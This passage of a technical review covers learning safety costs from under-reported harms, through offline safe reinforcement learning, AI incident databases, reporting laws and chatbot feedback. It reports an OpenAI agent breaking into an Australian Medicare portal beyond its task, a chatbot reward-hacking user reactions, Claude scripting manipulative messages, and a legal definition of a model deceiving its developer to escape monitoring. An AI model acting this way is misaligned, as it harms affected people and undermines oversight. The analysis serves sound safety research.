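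Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL with 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled episodes on six tasks from the DSRL benchmark. It had the lowest cost on four of them. On a task with an ant-shaped robot, its average cost was 0.9 above that of a policy trained with true costs, while the gap for the next-best method was 25.7. On a task where a robot circles close to a boundary, the gap was 39.2 for SafeMIL and 4.8 for a simpler method that compared episodes without bags.

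The unlabelled data in those tests contained only very safe and very costly episodes. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows unlabelled episodes of any cost. Its cost model learns from the same kind of comparison, using short stretches of episodes. A second loss trains the model to represent steps from the same stretch similarly, so that it can learn more from a few labelled episodes.

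OSIL also trains a second network to predict the future cost of each action, and the policy imitates the unlabelled data while keeping that predicted cost low. A penalty grows when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than those in the log. OSIL therefore doesn't have to accept or discard whole episodes. Burnwal and colleagues report that, averaged over six DSRL tasks, its safety was nearly 2.8 times better than the best alternative's. But the method still assumes that labelled episodes cost more than unlabelled ones on average, and it learns only from the harms that have labels.

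Neither SafeMIL nor OSIL is suited to enforcing a fixed budget, because comparisons determine the order of costs much better than their size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies this problem for comparisons made by people, who also label each episode as within or over the limit. Real costs often have a heavy tail, since one collision can lead to several more. The Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution, which underestimates the average cost.

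For example, suppose nine drives each have a safety cost of 2 and a tenth has a safety cost of 100. The average is 11.8, which exceeds the budget of 10. A learned model that sets the limit at zero might score the nine drives −1 each and the tenth 3. These scores rank every drive correctly and put only the tenth over the limit, but they average −0.6, so the policy appears to meet the budget.

Li and colleagues add a "dead zone" to the loss. The ordinary loss for an unsafe episode, −log σ(Ĉ), where σ is the logistic function, becomes small once Ĉ is well above zero. They replace it with −log σ(Ĉ − δ), which becomes small only once Ĉ is well above δ. With δ = 10, the training that gave the tenth drive a cost of 3 would instead give it 13. The average would then be 0.4, which correctly puts the policy over budget.

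The dead zone provably raises the learned costs of unsafe episodes. The proof does not show that the resulting average is right, and a badly chosen δ could make the policy too cautious or not cautious enough. The dead zone also doesn't help when the annotator misses a harm, because training still pushes an episode's estimated cost below zero if it is labelled safe.

People who compare randomly chosen conversations can notice harms that no user reported, as auditors do. The comparisons in SafeMIL and OSIL lack this advantage because no person made them. The method of Li and colleagues also needs new labels while the policy is training, so a fixed log is not enough to run it in full.

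### Spreading a recorded stop over earlier steps

RCI, a method by Gelo and colleagues, spreads the cost of a monitor's stop over earlier steps. It trains a sequence model to predict from the steps so far whether the episode will end in a stop. The cost of each step is the change in that prediction. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to 1 for a stopped episode and 0 for any other.

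The equivalence theorem follows from this correction. The changes in the prediction add up to the final prediction, which the correction replaces with the recorded cost. Each episode therefore keeps its total cost, and each policy keeps its average cost. As a result, the same policies meet the budget, and the best policy among them doesn't change. This holds even if the sequence model predicts badly. In practice, the spread-out costs are easier to learn from than a single 1 at the end.

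The theorem preserves the recorded cost, including its missing harms. Suppose the model's prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.7 over three steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | |
| Cost if the monitor stopped the episode | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cost if the monitor missed the violation | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, the model has learned from other episodes that this one is dangerous, but the correction cancels that information and gives the most dangerous step a negative cost. An operator could instead make the costs sum to a corrected estimate of the harm probability, such as one from PU learning. The theorem would then preserve the corrected estimate. Gelo and colleagues did not test this small change to RCI.

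On a highway task and a robot-arm task, RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold without a significant loss of reward. Gelo and colleagues also tested it with faulty labels, moving each stop by up to 15 steps in one test and flipping 20 percent of the safety labels in the other. Violations rose less under RCI than under the alternatives. However, the second test does not simulate under-reporting, because it flipped labels in both directions.

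The results also come from the trained policies that had the fewest violations according to true safety labels. An operator who has only recorded violations might instead choose the policy whose harms people report least.

### Costs that do not depend on harm reports

Another approach is to label safe behaviour instead of harm. Peng and Billard's robotics paper *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) uses an expert's demonstrations as the labelled class. The unlabelled class comes from a policy that seeks reward in a simulator, and includes only attempts that earn more than the expert did from the same starting point. The expert would presumably have taken these better routes if they were safe, so each probably contains some unsafe states, but nobody knows which.

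A classifier then learns to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states. Under SCAR, its output is f times the probability that a state is safe, where f is the share of safe states that carry a label. A state is more likely safe than not when the output exceeds 0.5f, so with f = 0.4 the threshold is 0.2. The policy trains again with a penalty for states that score below the threshold, and its new attempts help refine the constraint. The method also stores the most clearly unsafe states from each round and uses them again in later rounds.

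SCAR requires the expert and the policy to visit safe states in similar proportions. Peng and Billard (2024) consider this unrealistic in many environments, and their paper *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* replaces it with a distance rule. The method treats states far from every demonstration as reliably unsafe and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the demonstrations. The rule requires a clear division between safe and unsafe states, and someone has to set the distance by hand. With a distance of zero, the method would rule out almost everything the expert did not do.

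They tested it with ten demonstrations on a robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders. One version found 94 percent of the unsafe space, and its policy was in that space on fewer than 0.5 percent of steps. But only 48 percent of the space it ruled out was unsafe.

Missing harm reports cannot bias this method, because it uses none. It relies on every demonstration being safe, so an operator could not use all the conversations that drew no complaint. The 955 conversations that experts found harmless in the earlier audit would be a better choice, although the chatbot would also need simulated users to practise on. The assumption about reward is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a new chatbot may earn higher ratings than the old one by giving better answers, and the method would treat those higher ratings as a sign of a violation.

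A written rule can also supply the missing costs. Xue and colleagues developed PROCO for logs with few or no violations. They give a language model a description of the task and the constraint, and ask it for a cautious cost function that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe. PROCO checks the function against up to 100 known unsafe steps, if any are available, and requires it to flag all of them. It also checks what share of the supposedly safe log the function flags. If that share is outside a set range, the language model tries again with feedback.

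PROCO then learns from the log how actions change the situation, and simulates what would happen if the policy continued from recorded states. It keeps the simulated episodes that end in a violation and uses them to help identify states that are still safe but from which a violation is unavoidable. To allow for errors in the simulation, it uses several learned models and takes the worst of their predictions. The paper's introduction reports safety improvements of over 400 percent on logs that contain only safe data.

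This approach could correct some of the false zeros in a harm log, because PROCO relabels the existing records with the new cost function. For example, a rule against discouraging visits to the doctor would assign a cost to answers that do this, even if no user had complained. But the rule must cover the harm explicitly, and the record must contain enough information to apply the rule.

PROCO's check on the safe log could also backfire if the log contains hidden harms. In the chatbot example, 4.5 percent of unreported conversations are harmful. If the operator allowed the cost function to flag at most 2 percent of unreported conversations, a perfect function would fail the check, and the language model would get feedback to be less cautious. The operator could avoid this by running the check on audited conversations.

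### An experiment that hides harms by type

In the tests of the methods that learn from harm labels, simple rules determined which harms had one.

| Method | Harms with a label |
|---|---|
| SafeDICE | Random episodes from the policy that also produced the unlabelled harms |
| SafeMIL | 50 episodes from the costliest quarter |
| OSIL | 50 random episodes from the costliest 30 percent |
| RCI | Every violation, apart from the tests with faulty labels |

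The labelling rules for SafeMIL and OSIL favour severe harms, as real reporting sometimes does. But among harms of the same severity, none of these rules makes one kind less likely to be labelled than another. The labelled data therefore included examples of most kinds of harm that the policies needed to avoid.

Two further tests of OSIL come closer to the problem. When Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of labelled episodes from 50 to 5 on one task, the policy became less safe, which they attribute to poorer coverage of harmful behaviour. In the other test, which used two tasks, they included low-reward episodes in the labelled set, so that high-cost behaviour was underrepresented. None of the methods they compared learned a safe policy on either task. This suggests that gaps in coverage matter a great deal, but the test also changed what a label meant, so it does not isolate the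 effect of missing reports. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that OSIL may fail to avoid harmful behaviours missing from the labelled set. Their test with noisy labels simulates false reports by replacing some of the labelled harms with ordinary episodes.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. In DSRL's navigation tasks, a robot incurs costs both for entering hazard zones and for touching obstacles, and the simulator can tell these apart. Suppose a log of 10,000 episodes contains 500 with a hazard violation and another 500 with an obstacle violation. The experimenter could train each method on the same episodes with four sets of labels:

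| Labels | Reporting probability, hazards | Reporting probability, obstacles | Labelled hazards | Labelled obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Even reporting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven reporting | 0.19 | 0.01 | 95 | 5 |
| One kind hidden | 0.20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The last three sets have the same expected number of labels, so any difference between their results would come from which harms are missing, not how many. The experimenter would have to choose all settings from the recorded labels alone, as an operator would, then run each finished policy in the simulator and count real violations of each kind. Recorded violations are not enough, because they can fall while real harm rises, as they did when the chatbot operator retrained on complaints. Further runs could add the corrections, such as weighting each report by 1/e(x) or labelling a few hundred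 random episodes. The published tests of SafeDICE, SafeMIL, OSIL and RCI do not include this experiment.

The bias derived earlier suggests that uneven labels would reduce hazard violations but leave obstacle violations at least as common as before. But a robot may hit obstacles and enter hazard zones for the same reason, such as moving too fast, in which case labels for one kind of harm would help it avoid both. Recommending wrong doses and discouraging a doctor's visit probably have less in common, so a good result with the robot would not show that uneven labels are enough for a chatbot.

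## Applying the corrections to AI incident databases

An experimenter can count the violations hidden from the labels in a simulator, but nobody can count all the unreported harms from AI systems in public use. The broadest records of harm from these systems are two databases built mostly from news stories: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. An operator can use them to learn about kinds of harm that its own users never report. Estimating how common those harms are is much harder, and most methods from drug safety monitoring fail when the reports are news stories.

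### How a harm becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had 1,460 incidents at the time, and that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, and human editors then decide whether each one describes an incident.

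The OECD monitor automatically takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated stories. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a case that journalists return to months later can become several entries.

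Before a harm enters either database, someone has to notice it, recognise AI as a cause, record it and tell someone else. A journalist usually has to write about it, and the story has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers to reach the databases most often. They contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single victim can afford to sue and no journalist covers it, so the harm probably never reaches the databases.

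So the reporting probability e(x) varies widely, and it depends on facts that an operator's log seldom contains, such as whether the victim has a lawyer.

### Why companies stay silent

The companies that run AI systems know the most about how those systems fail, but few share what they know. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, blames liability. McGregor points out that a person suing for damages has to establish a harm, and that person's lawyers would look for the company's own account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand related lawsuits pending. Many companies instead keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which avoid the word "harm".

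A regulator that wants both information and accountability has a related problem, because companies may not voluntarily report to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems pursue both goals.

Liability also tends to grow with severity, so companies may be least willing to disclose the harms that journalists most want to cover. Any correction would then have to treat company disclosures and news reports differently.

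### A comparison with California's crash reports

California's collision reports offer a rare check on incident counts based on news. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the collision reports with autonomous-vehicle entries in the AI Incident Database. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

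The database listed 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the state recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for delays in news coverage, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Such small counts would account for some of this weakness. Suppose California averaged 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each collision had the same 8 percent chance of being recorded in the database. The expected correlation would be only about 0.42. But with 85 months of data, the 95 percent interval around 0.123 runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, which is entirely below 0.42. If those assumed figures are roughly right, small counts alone do not explain the result.

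Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, based on the level and trend of each series. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. Much of the disagreement came from months without an entry. The phase was "no evidenced occurrence" for 46 of the 85 months in the database, but for none in the collision reports. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

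The test was somewhat unfair to the database, because its entries covered places outside California and included Teslas that a human was supervising. A better test would match individual entries to individual collisions.

Still, news counts can mislead. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions then fell to almost zero, but the database's incident count was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The rise was not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in media coverage.

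They argue that informed people can still learn a good deal by reading the entries. In their own reading, they identified Cruise's expansion in California in 2022 and its exit in 2023. They acknowledge that these changes in the number of cars on the road are not changes in the risk of each car.

### Chatbots and self-harm

There is no mandatory count of harm from chatbots, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from publicly available figures. They focused on conversations in which people in the US sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged either one or failed to discourage it.

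The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries described a suicide. Of the 2025 entries, six described individual cases, three described safety tests that had provoked harmful responses, and three were composite stories about many users or chatbots. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries covered 2 instances of harm and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the composite stories accounted for nearly all of the increase.

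The separate estimate multiplies three quantities:

undesired responses = weekly users × share who discuss suicide × share of responses that are undesired.

OpenAI reported that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published test results for several models to infer that 60 percent of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They estimated the number of US chatbot users from ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic.

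| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired responses per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 |

Entries rose sixfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. If the estimate is right, anyone who judged the chatbots' safety by the number of entries would have wrongly concluded that they had become less safe.

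The totals depend on strong assumptions. OpenAI measured its failure rates on conversations chosen because they were challenging, so the rates probably overstate failures in ordinary use. If models failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the total for 2025 would be 400,000. The estimate also applies one company's figures to every chatbot, and it applies a share of users reported in October 2025 to two whole years. With rough allowances for error, the authors' model gives a 59 percent probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 percent probability that harm per conversation rose. In the remaining cases, the trend was too small to classify.

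Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. In December, 243 million weekly users would have had about 1.6 million such conversations. At a failure rate of 8 percent, these would have produced about 126,000 undesired responses, compared with a monthly average of about 330,000 for the year.

Dividing 12 entries by 4 million responses would not give a reporting rate, because an entry typically describes a death, a lawsuit or a pattern across many users, while an undesired response counts even if the user was not harmed. A reporting rate for deaths would require the number of deaths to which chatbots contributed, which neither figure provides.

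### Drug safety methods applied to news reports

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two independent lists. The two incident databases are not independent, because both rely mainly on the news, so the estimate will usually be too low.

The method is of little use here, as the self-harm entries for 2025 show. The AI Incident Database had six individual cases. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories. The estimated total would be 6 × 3/3 = 6 if all three were among the six, and 6 × 3/1 = 18 if only one was. An analyst who matched three cases without first removing the duplicates and composite stories would get 6 × 77/3 = 154. None of these estimates includes cases that could never have reached the news.

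A useful second list would have to find harms in another way, for example through hospital records or a survey of users. Aviation comes close to this because it has several reporting channels. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent that duplicated reports from other sources. Capture-recapture needs this kind of overlap, and AI has no comparable set of reporting channels.

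The reporting odds ratio, which compares the mix of harms reported for different products, is vulnerable to the notoriety effect. For example, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide draws attention to one harm from one chatbot, which inflates the ratio for that combination.

Small counts also make the ratio imprecise. Suppose chatbot X has six entries about self-harm and six about other harms, while its competitors have three and twelve. The ratio is (6/6)/(3/12) = 4, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 22.

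Abraham and colleagues instead tried to model publicity directly, using 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention, and measured exposure by the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high, whereas the raw counts surged only in 2023.

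This result held up when they varied the model's settings, and they consider it a defensible starting point for expert judgment, but it is weak evidence about actual risk. Bookmarks do not measure how many deepfakes people make. Searches may also rise because harm has risen, and the adjustment would then remove part of what it is meant to reveal. The same general approach also failed in the California comparison, the one case where they could check it.

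### Mandatory reports and human driving benchmarks

Mandatory reports make it possible to calculate an incident rate if exposure is also known. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 in the federal crash reports that NHTSA requires for automated vehicles. From industry figures, they estimated that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, but the rate still fell unless that figure is more than 70 percent too high.

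Reports like these could also calibrate a news database. Abraham and colleagues found 39 database incidents in a period when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. That is 18 percent of the federal rate for 2024. This percentage is only a rough estimate of the reporting rate, because the periods differ and some of the 39 incidents happened outside California. A proper calibration would match entries to crashes and estimate separate rates for deaths, injuries and damage. Even then, rates for driving would be of little use in estimating how often journalists cover bad medical advice from a chatbot.

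An obvious constraint for an automated car is that it should crash no more often than a human driver. Human crashes go unreported too, so the benchmark also needs correcting. Abraham and colleagues cite a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The automated vehicles' rate of 5.4 looks much worse, but the federal reporting rules can cover minor collisions that human drivers would never report to the police. The two rates would be equal if police recorded only 39 percent of comparable human crashes.

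The correction should allow for severity. Suppose the 2.1 consists of 0.6 crashes with injuries, of which police record 70 percent, and 1.5 with damage only, of which they record 40 percent. The corrected benchmark is then

0.6/0.7 + 1.5/0.4 = 4.6 crashes per million miles.

If police actually record 60 percent of damage-only crashes, the benchmark is only 3.4, and an analyst who assumed 40 percent would let the automated car crash over a third more often than a human driver. Correcting the benchmark for missing reports loosens the constraint, while correcting the count of the system's own harms tightens it. A cautious analyst would therefore assume the highest plausible reporting rate for human crashes and the lowest for the automated system. If police record nearly all severe crashes, comparing only those reduces the dependence on these rates, but severe crashes are rarer, so the comparison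 needs more miles.

### What the law requires companies to report

Few AI harms fall under a reporting law. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

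The start date is less clear, though the duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for systems covered by existing product legislation to August 2, 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules due for delay when it wrote about the provisional deal. But the online copy of the law in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gave August 2, 2026 as the start date after the amendments took effect.

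Under a separate EU duty, providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nothing requires the authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive under either duty, so researchers may never see them.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, a "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

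- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the amended law uses California's definition.

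Wei and Heim report that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report illegal content to the government. In the US Congress, a bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would create a path towards federal incident reporting. McGregor describes the bill's starting points as voluntary.

If a user became ill after following a chatbot's advice, the illness would probably not trigger a report under SB 53. Harms outside a law's definition have zero probability of being reported under that law.

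### The Medicare portal breach

News of even a serious incident can take months to reach the people it affects. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

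| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the prime minister was extremely concerned about the breach and that the company had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

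An incident database compiled in July would not have included this breach, and a system trained on OpenAI's logs at that point could have learned that the agent's actions were harmless. The usual correction for delay divides the number of reports received so far by the share that normally arrive by then. If 60 percent of reports arrive within a month, 30 reports after one month imply an eventual total of 50. This works when delays follow a stable pattern. OpenAI found this breach only through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so the delay depended on when the company decided to look. Without the review, the harm might never have been recorded, and the correction would not have accounted for it.

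The breach would probably not have been reportable under SB 53 either, because no injuries are known and the published account does not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI.

### Which constraints incident data can inform

Incident data are most useful for deciding what a constraint should cover. One well-documented case shows that a kind of harm can happen, whatever the reporting rate. An operator who reads about a chatbot encouraging self-harm can add that behaviour to a written cost function, auditors' instructions and pre-release tests. If the operator decides that the behaviour is never acceptable, they can set a hard constraint against it without estimating how common it is.

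Entries can also show that harm has exceeded a limit. Suppose a regulator allowed one serious case for every 10 million conversations about suicide or self-harm. With about 12 million such conversations in 2025, the six individual cases in the AI Incident Database would already be too many, if all six were serious and the chatbots had contributed to them. But a company with no entries could still have exceeded the limit.

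An operator needs both a reporting rate and a measure of exposure to enforce a limit such as harm in at most 1 percent of conversations. Mandatory crash reports and mileage come close to providing these for automated driving, but database entries drawn from news coverage do not provide them for chatbots. Such entries are also a poor basis for requiring that a new version be no more harmful than the old one, because publicity can change between releases.

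An algorithm also can't train on the entries directly, because a news story rarely contains the full sequence of situations and actions, and without it there is no step to assign a cost to. The company that ran the system may still have that sequence. It could find the conversation behind a news story, search its log for similar ones, and have experts check a random sample of them to estimate how often the same harm occurred without being reported.

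## Applying the corrections to chat logs, user reports and agent monitors

Most harm labels in a chatbot company's log come from users, who complain or click a thumbs-down button, and from automated monitors that raise an alarm. Both miss some kinds of harm far more often than others.

### Who reports a harm in a chat

Users report a harm only if they see it and object to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to judgments and actions at odds with their own values. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

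In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these effects received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Regret that comes after the conversation ends may never appear in the log. The study measured the potential for harm because a conversation seldom shows what the user did next.

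Other users want the harmful answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the examples they read, users tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an improper request. One user praised a reply to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules. A system that learned from this feedback would treat the reply as a success.

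The victim may also be someone who never sees the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude had called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users what to do about the relationship, and scripted romantic messages that included manipulation tactics. The person who receives such a message cannot report the conversation behind it, so the reporting probability e(x) is close to zero unless the user objects.

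Users catch errors that automated checks miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into good answers and asked language models to improve them. A small model fixed 78 percent of the errors with simulated user feedback and 43 percent without it. A larger model fixed 96 percent with the feedback and 86 percent without it.

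They then had another model compare the original and corrected answers in the cases that the larger model had fixed only with feedback. This other model preferred the corrected answer in just 55 percent of those cases. An operator who uses a language model as an auditor could therefore miss some of the errors that users notice.

Not every complaint is about a harm. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also examined criticism from real conversations, and a model judged that 48 percent of it would apply to every user who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

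Finding complaints in chat text adds another step at which reports can be missed. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find feedback in whole conversations. It found 36 percent of the feedback that human annotators had marked, and 61 percent of what it flagged was correct.

### Training on user reactions

Meta's chatbot lets users add a heart, called a Love reaction, to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these reactions, then used its predictions as a reward for training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. About 0.1 percent of messages receive a Love reaction, and the researchers labelled all the others 0 in the predictor's training data.

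The predictor was good at forecasting reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on its predictions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering unsafe examples out of the predictor's training data helped only slightly.

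In a live test, the version with the most weight on the predictor received 28 percent more Love reactions than the baseline. It also showed reward hacking, earning a higher reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the share of the chatbot's answers containing the word rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent. In some conversations it said goodbye in every reply. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. On prompts designed to test safety, its violation rate rose from 11.4 to 12.7 percent, even though training still included the safety reward.

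Using a predicted complaint rate as the cost could fail in a similar way. The versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close the conversation. A chatbot trained to avoid complaints might also learn to close conversations, because a user who has left can't complain in the chat.

Han and colleagues also raised the share of messages with a Love reaction to 10 percent in the training data to give the predictor enough examples. An operator who does this with harm reports has to undo its effect on the predicted probabilities before dividing them by a reporting rate. Raising the share of reports from 0.1 to 10 percent multiplies the odds of a report by 111. A predicted probability of 50 percent, or odds of 1, therefore corresponds to odds of 1/111 in the original log, or a probability of 0.9 percent.

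### How ImplicitRM separates liking from reacting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for users who like an answer but do not react. Their method, ImplicitRM, learns from actions such as copying an answer. It assumes that a copy appears in the log only if the user likes the answer and is also inclined to act:

recorded copy = preference × action.

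Both factors are 0 or 1, which gives four groups:

| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to act | Copy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative, active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive, passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative, passive | No | No | No |

A copied answer must belong to the first group. For any other answer, the method estimates the probability of each remaining group. One small neural network estimates y, the probability that the user likes the answer, and another estimates t, the probability that the user is inclined to act. Leaving out a tiny constant that the method adds, the group probabilities for an uncopied answer are

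- positive, passive: y(1 − t)/(1 − yt)
- negative, active: (1 − y)t/(1 − yt)
- negative, passive: (1 − y)(1 − t)/(1 − yt).

With y = 0.6 and t = 0.3, the group probabilities are 51, 15 and 34 percent. The preference network then trains as if there were a 51 percent chance that the user liked the answer, and the action network as if there were a 15 percent chance that the user was inclined to act. The method recalculates the group probabilities with the updated networks and repeats the training.

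Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of rated answers. They compared it with PU methods, noisy-label methods, and debiasing methods, which correct for uneven reactions but treat uncopied answers as disliked. The table shows each method's R², the share of the variation in the true labels that its predictions explained.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
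| Counting every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best debiasing method | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Best PU or noisy-label method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three, although a noisy-label method called SelectMix had a lower average absolute error on the first two. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing ImplicitRM's positive, passive group lowered its R² to 0.68, and stopping its action network from learning lowered it to 0.65.

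The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF reflect how harmful an answer is, so a preference model trained on them rewards safe answers. Wang and colleagues used such models to train a chatbot and tested it with harmful requests. On HarmBench, 16 percent of the chatbot's answers were unsafe with the model that counted uncopied answers as disliked, 10 percent with SelectMix and 7 percent with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, the figures were 23, 16 and 12 percent. Another language model judged the answers and counted refusals as safe, so these tests wouldn't show whether the chatbot also refused harmless requests.

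### Whether ImplicitRM finds the true probabilities

Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But calculating those probabilities requires the true values of y and t, and the log alone is not enough to separate them.

Alternating between the two networks does not solve this. Suppose 1 percent of a certain kind of record carries a report, and each round fully updates y and t for that kind. Every round multiplies 1 − y and 1 − t by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes. The final estimates therefore depend on the starting guesses:

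| Starting y | Starting t | Final y | Final t | Final y × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.8% | 35% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 35% | 2.8% | 1% |

All three results fit the log perfectly. ImplicitRM's figures would differ because it takes smaller steps and its networks generalise across records, but nothing in the loss favours the true pair.

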